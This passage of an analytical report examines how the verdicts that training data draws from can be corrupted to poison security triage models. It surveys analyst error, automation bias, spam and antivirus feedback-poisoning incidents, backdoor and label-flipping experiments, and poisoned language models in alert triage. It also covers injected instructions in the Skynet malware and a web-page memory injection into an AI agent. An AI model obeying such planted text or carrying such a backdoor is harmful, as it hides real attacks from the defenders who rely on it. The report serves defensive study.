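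Incentives influence which way an uncertain analyst errs. Interviewees at managed SOCs told Alahmadi and colleagues that they report almost anything suspicious, because missing a real attack would make them look incompetent or lead to fines. Some SOCs assess analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick verdicts of "harmless". A model trained on verdicts learns these habits along with the analysts' knowledge, and a model trained on verdicts from several SOCs learns a mixture of their habits.

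A single mistake in a bulk decision can produce many wrong labels. When an analyst selects a page of similar alerts and closes them together, an alert that differs from the rest gets the same label as the others. Grouping alerts into investigations can have a similar effect, even when the analyst is not rushing. In Sophos's six-month dataset, Turcotte and colleagues count 161,886 investigated alerts in 30,194 investigations, an average of more than five alerts each. Microsoft's training software gives an incident with conflicting grades the majority grade, with ties going to "true positive", so an incident with two "benign" grades and one "true positive" is labelled "benign". These figures indicate how many labels one mistake can affect, but not how often analysts make mistakes.

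Evidence can also arrive after the verdict. An analyst may reasonably close an alert about an unusual login on Monday and learn on Friday that someone had stolen the password. The verdict is then a bad label unless somebody changes it. An analyst busy with the theft has little reason to reopen a ticket that no longer affects the response. Clients report many such errors to Sophos, but an in-house SOC has no clients to report them.

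### Accepting the model's suggestion

Once a triage model suggests verdicts, an analyst can make a mistake by agreeing with it. These mistakes are a particular problem in training data because the model's error looks like an independent human judgment. AACT leaves out alerts that the model closed itself, but this doesn't remove these errors, since a person recorded the verdict.

Microsoft reports that users responded positively to 89% of its system's recommendations, measured by whether they confirmed or dismissed them. The figure combines suggested grades, similar past incidents and response actions. Even careful analysts would be expected to accept most suggested grades, because the system shows one only when it expects to be right at least 90% of the time. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show how often analysts confirm wrong suggestions, which is what matters for the training data,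 because the 11% they dismissed may not have been the wrong ones.

Microsoft also retrains the grading model every week on its customers' grades. Freitas and Gharib's ten-step training procedure has no step that separates grades analysts gave before a suggestion from those they gave after it. If analysts accept some wrong suggestions, the next model is trained on those errors, and its measured accuracy may rise because it is tested on grades from the same source.

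Research on analysts' trust in such systems gives reason for concern but no error rate. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) combined a survey of 248 SOC professionals with 24 interviews and found that participants were willing to accept the output of less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant. They may act differently on a real alert than they say they would. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners that could come closer to measuring actual behavior, but leaves it to future work for lack of resources and ethics approval.

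Another approach is to have the software do everything except decide the verdict. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers embedded in a SOC built an assistant that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report. They used it in their own triage until they were comfortable relying on its output to close tickets, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. Analysts chose when to use it and made the final decision. This removes the most direct pressure to agree with the software, though an analyst who reads only the evidence it selected may still be deferring to it.

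### Labels outside the SOC

Malware researchers have dealt with changing labels for longer. They commonly label files with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on each file, because checking by hand is slow. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts an analyst's capacity at about 80 samples a day. The engines' verdicts on a file can flip from harmless to malicious or back. *SEED* describes labels based on VirusTotal as unstable, so its continual-learning system waits for a fixed period before adding new examples to its replay buffer, to give the labels time to settle.

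Google's reverse-shell detector gives the newest verdicts the most weight instead of waiting for labels to settle. Waiting makes sense for malware because the file stays the same and antivirus companies keep re-examining it. A closed alert usually isn't examined again, and the logs around it may expire. A SOC that copied the delay would gain little unless someone used the time to review verdicts. Without such reviews, an unchanged verdict isn't evidence that it was right. Antivirus labels look unreliable partly because the companies correct them in public.

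Even when researchers know that an attack took place, they may disagree about which events belong to it. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits intrusion detectors that map how processes, files and network connections on a computer affect one another, and that flag suspicious items on the map. Two research projects, ThreaTrace and Orthrus, published lists of attack items for the same recorded data. In a set of 357,173 items, ThreaTrace's list marks 12,852 as part of the attack and Orthrus's marks 46.

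Moon and colleagues took the saved output of a third detector, MAGIC, and changed only the list used to grade it. Its precision, the share of flagged items that count as attacks, was 94.4% with ThreaTrace's labels and below 0.1% with those of Orthrus. Much of the gap arises because ThreaTrace's list marks far more items as attacks. The scoring rule also affects precision. Only seven of the 994 alarms raised by ThreaTrace's detector were on items in its own list, but its reported precision is 93.8% because its scoring gives credit for attack items near an alarm. The audit does not establish which list is right. These are benchmark labels, not analysts' verdicts, but a SOC faces the same choice when it decides whether "attack" covers only the malicious program or every alert that the program set off.

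### Error or local standard

Researchers who use analysts' verdicts make incompatible assumptions about them. Amalapuram and colleagues treat unstable labels as noise to keep out of training, as do the methods for finding wrong verdicts. Jalalvand and colleagues assume that analysts' validated alerts are "high-quality training data". Chen and colleagues, whose REFINE agent learns from verdicts, regard disagreement as a legitimate difference in standards, which may also change over time. In their example, analysts escalate a known malicious address until the firewall blocks it, after which they can dismiss it.

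Fieldwork gives the last view some support. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that local organisational practice strongly shaped triage, and the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues describe exist only because organisations tolerate different things. But a verdict often answers both whether an attacker caused the event and whether this organisation wants to act on it. Two SOCs can disagree on the second question and both be right, but if they disagree on the first about the same event, at least one is wrong. A SOC that recorded the two answers separately could change its policy without relabelling past attacks as harmless.

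Either view can do damage when applied to every case. If a SOC treated minority verdicts as noise and replaced them with the majority's, it would overrule the three analysts in the test by Moosmann and colleagues who called the connectivity check alarm true. According to the footnote, those three were right. If a SOC instead accepted every change as a new standard, it would mistake the intruder's 20 flipped verdicts for a decision to tolerate that kind of event, and a model trained on recent verdicts would learn to tolerate it too.

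To tell an error from a changed standard, someone has to know what happened, and for a closed alert often nobody does. An investigation usually reveals when an analyst has mistaken a harmless event for an attack, but an attack closed as harmless comes to light only if it causes visible trouble or another alert leads back to it. In 2013, staff at the US retailer Target ignored an alarm about the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data, and the alarm became public knowledge because the theft was enormous. An intruder who looks around and leaves may never give anyone a reason to reopen the ticket, so a count of corrected verdicts will tend to leave out the errors most dangerous to a triage model.

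A second analyst reviewing randomly chosen closed alerts would find some of these errors, but may lack the same context or make the same mistake. Staged attacks provide a more reliable check on verdicts because the testers know what they did and when. However, these tests only measure how well analysts recognise attacks the testers thought of, and someone still has to decide which alerts the attack caused.

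## Reported cases of manipulated feedback in deployed systems

Most public reports of people misleading a security product through false feedback concern spam filters and antivirus software, which both accept judgments from outside. Any Gmail user can mark a message as spam or not spam, and antivirus companies share suspicious files and detections with their rivals. Outsiders have less access to a SOC's label store, but the antivirus cases in particular show how a false judgment spreads and what eventually exposes it.

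### Spam reported as legitimate mail

Google's Elie Bursztein reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to try to make Gmail's filter more lenient. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether more spam reached people's inboxes, so his account is good evidence that spammers tried this but doesn't show whether it worked.

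He recommends three defences, which would protect unevenly against the intruder in the invented example. The first is to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. This works against mass reporting, but the intruder changed only 0.04% of the labels. The second is to run the new model beside the old one and compare their outputs. The two would disagree on about five of the week's 2,000 alerts. An engineer might dismiss this as normal variation unless someone noticed that all five shared a pattern. The third is a gold set, a protected collection of carefully checked examples that a new model must classify correctly before it goes into service. The set would stop the poisoned model only if it included examples of this kind of attack.

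Bursztein also describes false feedback meant to get legitimate content penalized. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. The antivirus cases are closer to this than to the Gmail case, because they involved making harmless files look dangerous.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

The US research non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2020), includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants.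 Some variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

An earlier version of MITRE's entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to McAfee's Christiaan Beek and his team. It also claims that the variants poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise the ransomware family. The case shows that someone flooded a shared source of training data, but neither version of the entry includes measurements of any model before and after the flood, so the damage to a model is only asserted. It is also debatable whether "ransomware" is a wrong label for a broken copy of ransomware. MITRE names no culprit, lists no references and dates the case only to 2020.

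MITRE has better evidence of an effect in the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users coordinated to send it abusive messages, and it began to produce similar language. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologised. Users produced some of the output with a "repeat after me" command, but MITRE records that Tay later used such language unprompted. Tay was not a security system and did not learn from analysts' verdicts.

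### Copied detections

In 2009 a German computer magazine made a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* describes a larger version of this test, which the company presented to journalists in January 2010. Its staff made 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files.

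The other ten files could have served as a control group, but Kaspersky Lab didn't publish how many of them rivals flagged. Without that number, it is hard to tell copying from coincidence, and the company conceded that some detections probably came from rivals' own aggressive rules for spotting suspicious files. ESET, a competitor that was not among the 14, also objected in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one product had merely called them "suspicious". It cited a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler settings. If the test caused this, the false detections had spread to files that nobody had labelled.

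Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test without giving any false verdict itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. This is one executive's recollection of a test on two files, but it suggests that an honest error can spread the same way as a planted one.

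A SOC that treats agreement between antivirus engines as confirmation can mistake one company's error for 14 independent judgments. Analysts' verdicts have the same weakness if the second analyst sees the first one's answer.

### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

At about the same time, someone was using these sharing channels to make antivirus products block legitimate software. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) contains an early sign of this, an observation that some shared industry data seemed to be "poisoned" with clean files reported as widespread malware.

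The company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, later explained how such an attack had worked on its products in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015). He wrote that over several months in 2012 his laboratory received only several dozen slightly altered copies of popular programs, including the client for the games platform Steam. Someone had inserted malicious code where automatic systems would look for it. The laboratory's system correctly judged the copies malicious and stored them in its database. When the programs' real makers released updates in November 2012, Kaspersky's software found the updates very similar to the stored copies and flagged them as malware.

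Microsoft had the same trouble in March 2013, when customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed its anti-malware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause, a doctored file that closely resembled the real one. His team then found thousands more. In the same Reuters story, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, Avast said it had found doctored network drivers in several language versions, and AVG said it had received about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, until early 2013.

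Correcting labels would not have prevented these false alarms, because the doctored files contained malicious code and were rightly labeled malicious. The false alarms occurred when the products applied that verdict to similar but harmless files. An outsider who floods a SOC with harmless events that resemble an attack uses the same method in reverse. However, the antivirus products matched files against a database, and none of the companies reported that a trained model was at fault.

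The main accusation in the Reuters story was that Kaspersky Lab had carried out such attacks itself. Two anonymous former employees claimed that it had sabotaged rivals on and off for more than ten years, most actively from 2009 to 2013. They alleged that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software. Engineers supposedly studied rivals' products, inserted bad code into common programs, and sent the altered programs anonymously to VirusTotal.

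Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and described itself as a victim of the 2012 attack. Two weeks later, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky allegedly urged his staff to attack AVG. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) questioned whether the emails were genuine and repeated its denial.

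There is good evidence that the attacks happened, since several competing companies described similar doctored files. The evidence about who carried them out is much weaker. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. The period they gave matches AVG's account, but that doesn't help identify the attacker, because the dates would match whoever was responsible. Reuters stated that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case. An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013 and considered both a rival vendor and a malware author, without reaching a conclusion. Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to protect Kaspersky Lab, also doubted the accusation.

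### No confirmed case involving analysts' verdicts

None of the first 60 case studies in the July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue involves someone falsifying analysts' verdicts to mislead a triage model. The closest recent incident involves a malware prototype called Skynet, which Check Point Research found in June 2025. It contains text that instructs any language model analysing the file to report that it found no malware. The instruction failed on the models that Check Point tested, and the malware looked unfinished. If such an instruction worked on a triage agent whose verdicts became training labels, an outsider could plant a false label without access to the label store.

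MITRE also lists demonstrations of attacks on the memory of AI assistants. In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make the agent OpenClaw write malicious instructions into its own future prompts. The demonstration is relevant to triage agents that store analysts' feedback as lessons, though the malicious instructions came from a web page and not from feedback.

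The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned verdicts. Victims or researchers discovered the other cases because something conspicuous happened: printers stopped working, a chatbot insulted people, or thousands of reports arrived at once. When a triage model wrongly closes an alert, nobody complains. An investigator who suspects poisoning needs to know what each verdict was before someone changed it, and that history is lost if the system stores only the latest one.

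If each poisoned triage model had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known, the chance that 20 such attacks all stayed secret would be 36%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a million. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is surely higher for crude attacks than for careful ones. The lack of public reports is therefore better evidence against frequent mass relabelling than against occasional attacks that change 20 verdicts.

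### Would attackers bother?

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. The interviewees named poisoning more often than any other attack on machine learning as the one that would hurt them most. Their answers reflect how much damage they expected, not how often poisoning happens.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers usually defeat machine learning by simpler means than those in research papers. One of their examples, which MITRE also lists, comes from the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The attackers, who needed no access to the training data, fooled the component that recognises imitated brands by editing company logos by hand, although other components still caught the pages.

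Attackers who do gain access may also have easier options than changing labels. MITRE reports that Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 private registries of packaged software exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders write to them. The registries contained over 1,000 different AI models. An attacker who can replace a model doesn't need to poison it. Similarly, an intruder in a SOC may be able to suppress an alert by adding a rule, without waiting for the next retraining.

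But this argument applies mainly to technically elaborate poisoning, such as gradient-based attacks. The spammers who attacked Gmail only had to report messages as "not spam", and an intruder with the right permissions can change a verdict just as easily.

Automated triage also makes a false verdict more useful to an attacker. When people review every alert, wrongly closing one hides a single event, but when a model learns from the verdicts, the 20 changes in the invented example hide an attack every week for half a year. Bursztein observes that new kinds of attack often surge when they become profitable, as when a rising bitcoin price in late 2017 led criminals to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud. By the same reasoning, poisoning should become more attractive as SOCs let models close more alerts, but no one has measured such a trend.

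How much an intruder gains from changing verdicts also depends on how long they intend to stay. A suppression rule works at once but remains visible in the settings, where a colleague may question it. Changed verdicts take effect only after retraining, and then the model's behaviour looks like something it learned from analysts. That delay makes poisoning useless for a theft that takes two days. It matters less to an intruder who keeps access for several months, as one did in a 2025 case that Microsoft investigated and MITRE lists. MITRE's account of that case mentions no tampering with labels.

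## Experiments that poison spam filters, malware classifiers and intrusion detectors

The reported cases don't show how much a few false judgments can change a model. Researchers can measure this in experiments by training the same model with and without the poison and comparing the results. Most poisoning experiments now use image classifiers, although Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers studied poisoning in security software first. No experiment in this section uses analysts' verdicts on alerts. The nearest equivalent is a spam filter, because users may have sorted its training messages by hand.

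### Three early attacks that left the labels alone

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that sorts email into spam, legitimate and unsure. Their attacker could put any text in the body of an email and filled it with ordinary words. Whoever trained the filter would correctly label these emails as spam and add them to the training data. The ordinary words then became evidence of spam, and the filter began to hold back legitimate mail that contained them.

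SpamBayes starts from a count for each word:

raw spam score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a client's name appears in five of the legitimate messages and no spam. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails that contain the name, the name's score rises from 0 to 0.95. The score of a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and no spam would rise only to 0.17 under the same attack. As with alert patterns, the rarer the evidence, the fewer poisoned examples it takes to outweigh it. The filter then moderates the scores of rarely seen words and combines the most significant scores into one for the message.

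The filter misjudged so much legitimate mail after training on about 10,000 messages, 101 of them (1%) attack emails, that the researchers thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. The 1% figure understates the amount of attack text, because each attack email contained a dictionary of at least 90,000 words. The emails could be this long because an extra word never weakens the attack on this kind of filter. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a check on message size would probably have exposed them.

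In a narrower version of the attack, the attacker blocks one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the message is likely to include. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 target messages. (The paper gives the 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) Both versions cause false alarms, not missed attacks. Nelson and colleagues expected that attack emails labelled as legitimate could do more harm by letting spam through, but they did not let their attacker control the labels.

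In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that uses no labels. The detector uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main ways in which a network's traffic normally varies, and it flags traffic that departs from them. An attacker who adds extra traffic beforehand can distort what the detector learns as normal, so that it misses the later attack.

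If the detector retrains regularly, the attacker can also add the traffic gradually. A much simpler detector might flag any week in which traffic is more than 10% above the previous week's. Doubling the traffic at once would raise an alarm, but increasing it by 5% a week would not, and it would double the traffic in 15 weeks. A longer training window slows the attacker because older, lower traffic still counts toward the baseline. Rubinstein and colleagues studied one detection method on one kind of network, without recorded verdicts on the traffic. Their work is most relevant to anomaly detectors that learn what is normal from traffic an attacker can add to.

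In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues planted backdoors with correctly labelled files. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files to train a classifier, and they get many of them from feeds that anyone can submit to. Antivirus engines label these files, so an attacker can't choose the labels. The attacker instead submits harmless programs that contain a trigger (a chosen combination of feature values), and the engines correctly label them as harmless. Once a classifier has trained on these programs, the attacker adds the same trigger to malware so that the classifier will judge it harmless.

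The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushed a prediction towards "malicious" or "harmless", to find features that strongly influence the classifier. They report high success rates on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, including in some scenarios where the attacker knew only part of the training data or could not see inside the model. The poison was hard to find because harmless software varies so much. The attacker's main restriction is that the malware must still work once it carries the trigger, and the researchers built a tool that adds the trigger to Windows programs without breaking them.

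An outsider could try the same thing on a SOC by repeatedly triggering harmless alerts that share an unusual feature. Analysts would correctly close them, so a review of the verdicts would find no mistakes.

### Malware labelled as harmless

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) fed altered malware into the training data of a Windows malware classifier. Like AACT's, the classifier uses gradient-boosted decision trees. They changed each malicious file without breaking it, adding either imports (entries in the list of outside functions that a program uses) or sections (blocks of content) copied from harmless programs. They then labelled the altered files as harmless and retrained the classifier once.

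| Added to each malicious file | Poison in training data | Recall | False alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.67 |
| 2 imports and 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.68 |
| 5 imports and 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.70 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

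The smallest share of poison did the most damage, raising the share of malware that the classifier missed from 5.3% to 14.0%. More than twice as much poison of other kinds raised it to about 7%. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that this is because lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between the two classes. The kind of alteration changed along with the amount of poison, so the comparison doesn't show that adding more poison is safer. The harm came from the wrong labels rather than the alterations, because performance remained stable when the researchers labeled the altered files correctly.

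The last column of the table suggests another explanation for the lost recall. The classifier's ability to rank malware above harmless files hardly changed: the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one went from 99.22% to 99.18%. But the threshold, which the researchers had chosen to keep false alarms low, did change. Malware that is labeled "harmless" and still gets a high score counts as a false alarm, so keeping false alarms low requires a higher threshold. Files padded with harmless sections look less like malware and would raise the threshold less. This explanation fits all five rows, but the paper doesn't test it.

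If it is right, a SOC that sets its threshold from recorded verdicts, as Google does each day for its reverse-shell detector, could lose recall even if the model learns little from the poison. That damage would be easier to repair, since engineers could choose a new threshold on a gold set without retraining.

The researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the attacker did not have to obtain them. They did measure how often the altered files fooled the attacker's own stand-in classifier. Adding two imports changed its verdict from malicious to harmless for only 2.9% of files, compared with 50.8% for adding eight imports and eight sections. The files that did the most harm were therefore the least likely to get a false label by deceiving a similar classifier, though this doesn't matter if the attacker can write labels directly.

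Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that checks files before they enter the training data. It admits a file only if three classifiers agree, which look at byte frequencies, at text and libraries, and at file structure. The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structure classifier alone removed 94.2% of the altered files, while the other two removed 25.0% and 18.4%. However, these altered files, which had eight imports and eight sections, had lowered recall by less than two percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter would catch the two-import files, which did the most harm, although the researchers describe added imports as highly detectable too.

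The filter would also give a SOC a lot more to review. At 2,000 verdicts a week, losing 15.5% of the clean data would mean holding back 310 sound verdicts. The filter checks only new verdicts, so it would not have examined the old ones that the intruder in the invented example changed.

Dolejš and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They used 12,500 files, assumed that the attacker and defender extract similar features, and did not test poisoning over several rounds of retraining.

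### Chosen flips and random flips

In the malware experiment, every poisoned label marked a malicious file as harmless. An attacker who can change any label may do more damage by carefully choosing which ones to change. Calzavara and colleagues tested their Timber attack on random forests of up to 15 trees, flipping up to 10% of the training labels. They measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly and has a maximum of 1. On Spambase, a public dataset of emails, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.70. On Musk2, a dataset of molecules, it fell from 0.88 to 0.39, and a faster variant of the attack lowered it to 0.34.

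Much of the damage on Musk2 didn't require the full knowledge that Timber assumes. The better of two attacks that don't use the model lowered the score to 0.49. Both attacks finished within seconds, while Timber took more than an hour and a half.

Neither of the attacks that need less computation flips labels at random, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from choosing which labels to flip. Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that random flips do much less harm, but those results come from artificial data and a learning method designed for random errors, so the comparison with Timber is only rough.

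Defences recovered part of the loss. A voting defence related to Levine and Feizi's raised the F1 score on the poisoned Spambase data from 0.70 to 0.86. On Musk2 the score reached only 0.50 with this defence, far below the original 0.88. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings for these defences using separate validation data, which gave the defender the best chance.

Timber is designed to cause as many errors as possible, so a SOC that tests its models on a gold set should notice them. The researchers leave to future work attacks that make a forest miss specific events but otherwise work normally.

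### A replay buffer with every label wrong

Continual learning gives an attacker a smaller target than the whole training set. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, trained a neural network to classify network flows, which are summaries of single connections. They used CICIDS2017, a public dataset in which about 77% of the flows are benign. The detector learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages, two classes at a time. After each stage, it stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples of every class in a replay buffer.

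The attacker could write to the buffer but not the model. After each stage, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer. The detector's final accuracy was 99.95% with correct labels, but with wrong labels it fell to 0.53% for the smallest buffer and 0.52% for the two larger ones.

The paper's summary describes this as a collapse "at a 1% budget". The 1% is the share of examples that the buffer stores, and the attacker flipped the label on every one. By the last stage, the detector was training on about 3,500 new examples and 6,800 stored ones, so two-thirds of its training data had wrong labels. A reader who mistook the 1% for the share of labels flipped would greatly overestimate how fragile the detector is.

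A detector with no buffer also ended at 0.52%. By this measure, flipping every label did no more harm than deleting the buffer would have. Both scores match the share of test flows in the two classes taught last (1,181 of 227,723), which suggests that the detectors classified little else correctly.

The buffer is unusually important in this training schedule because benign traffic appears only in the first stage, so the detector depends on stored examples to keep recognizing it. A deployed detector receives benign traffic every day. When Ariffin and colleagues included benign traffic in every stage, the detector without a buffer finished at 77%. They consider that schedule more realistic but ran their poisoning attacks only on the original one, so the collapse to 0.5% probably overstates what the same attack would do to a deployed detector.

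Their second attack, which is harder to notice, planted a backdoor by changing the timing values of some stored flows and labelling them as benign. Timing is a plausible trigger because attackers can control how fast they send packets. Overall accuracy was still 99.92% with the smallest buffer and 97.76% with the largest, but the model classified almost every attack flow with the trigger as benign.

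Ariffin and colleagues put the success rate at 95% to 100%. Six of their nine estimates are between 95.1% and 100%, but the other three are above 100%, the highest at 220%. They calculated each rate by dividing the detector's additional mistakes by the number of flows that had received the trigger in that round. Those mistakes also included ordinary errors and flows with triggers from earlier rounds, which inflated the rates. All of the results come from one dataset and one random seed, so it is unknown how much they would vary between runs.

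### Attacks on the choice of examples

In active learning, an attacker can try to influence which examples people label. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* on images of clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, so their experiment resembles a SOC's work less than the malware and network experiments do. They started with a well-trained model and a pool of distorted images that it misclassified. Over ten rounds, the model selected 10% of the pool for labelling, mostly images it was uncertain about, and trained on the labels.

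The attacker altered 0.5% or 1% of the pool, all from one class, by adding a faint pattern that served as the trigger. The attacker also adjusted these images to make the model as uncertain about them as possible, which made it more likely to select them. The images then received their correct labels from a stored answer key, which the experiment used in place of human annotators.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one common selection rule picked 89% of the altered images when they made up 0.5% of the pool, compared with 9% for random selection. After training, the trigger made the model classify inputs as the attacker's class in 44% of cases with that rule and 16% with random selection. The highest success rate in any setting was 94%, but a different kind of trigger mostly failed.

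Nearly all of the selection happened in the first round. From a pool of 10,000 images, the model would have selected 100 for labeling in that round, about 45 of them poisoned. Zhi and colleagues found no drop in accuracy that would have warned the model's owner. An annotator who saw that almost half of a batch came from one class might have become suspicious, but the experiment had no annotator who could notice.

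The attack also requires a copy of the model. Cinà and colleagues write that attackers without one usually build a substitute and rely on the poison to work on the real model too. This approach failed when Zhi and colleagues prepared the images on a different model. Both selection and success fell to about the level of random selection, because models with similar accuracy were uncertain about different images.

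An outsider is unlikely to have a copy of a SOC's triage model, though an insider might. The risk also depends on how the system selects events for labelling. AACT samples evenly across alert categories, which gives an attacker less to exploit than a rule based on uncertainty. Google's detector sends analysts the highest-scoring events, so an attacker might get an event labelled just by making it look suspicious.

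### One retraining or many

Most of these experiments measure the damage after a single training run. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its filter about once a week, but compared only filters trained with and without the attack emails. Dolejš and colleagues retrained once, and Timber makes all its flips before training begins.

Repeated retraining helps an attacker who can act more than once, as the gradual attack on the network detector illustrates, but it may hinder one who acts only once. In the active-learning experiment, the attacker prepared all the images before the first round, and the model rarely selected an image later if it hadn't selected it in that round. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the model after the first round, which may have made it less uncertain about images designed for its earlier version.

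Ariffin and colleagues warn that corrupting the replay buffer once would affect all later training, but their experiment did not test this, because their label-flipping attacker corrupted the buffer again after every stage. To measure the lasting effect of a single intrusion, they would have had to flip the labels once and then continue training the detector with correct ones. None of these experiments includes a feedback loop like the one in the invented example, so their results after one retraining may understate the harm to a triage model.

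### Who needs control of the labels

The loss of recall in the malware experiment, Timber's results and the collapse of the intrusion detector all depend on false labels. To introduce false labels in a SOC, an attacker would need an insider, a stolen account or a way to deceive the analyst. The attacks on the spam filter, on Severi and colleagues' malware classifiers and on active learning succeeded with correct labels, and the network anomaly detector had no labels to change.

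The backdoor in the replay buffer is harder to classify. Ariffin and colleagues write that the attacker set the labels to benign, but they also describe the attack as changing the timing of flows that were already benign, in which case the labels would have been correct. Even then, the attacker would have needed to access the buffer, or to send real traffic with the chosen timing and wait for the detector to store it.

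A second analyst who checks every verdict could therefore stop the attacks that rely on false labels but not the others. To defend against the others, a SOC would have to consider where its training examples come from and could, for instance, limit how many alerts from one source enter the training window. An outsider's extra alerts also appear in the queue, where someone may ask why there are so many.

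None of these experiments flipped a few labels on one rare kind of attack and measured recall on that kind alone, so they leave the intruder's method untested. Timber and the flipped buffer caused errors of every kind, and the altered malware lowered recall on malware in general. The timing backdoor comes closest to the intruder's method because it let chosen attacks through while overall accuracy stayed high. But its attacker had to change the recorded events, while the intruder needs to change only the verdicts.

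## Experiments on language-model triage that learns from verdicts

The classifiers in those experiments stored what they learned in their parameters. A language model does the same if engineers fine-tune it, which means training it further on alerts labelled with verdicts to change its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). A triage system built on a language model can also store lessons from past verdicts in written instructions, or in a memory from which it retrieves the few past alerts most relevant to each new one.

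| Store | How a bad label enters | What a person can read | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Engineers train the model on it | Only the model's answers | Retrain without the label, or restore older weights |
| Written instructions | A language model writes a rule that fits it | The rule, but not always the verdicts behind it | Edit the rule |
| Retrieved memory | The system saves the alert with its verdict | Each entry | Change or delete the entry and any summaries of it |

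Weights are the hardest to correct, because engineers need special tracing methods to find which labels caused a wrong answer. A system may also use all three stores, in which case deleting a false entry from the memory does not correct a model already fine-tuned on it.

### Mislabelled alerts in fine-tuning

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the intruder's method. In its scenario, a security team replaces its local language model with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark but has been trained to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice. The attacker supplies a finished model, but false verdicts in a SOC's own label store could produce the same training data.

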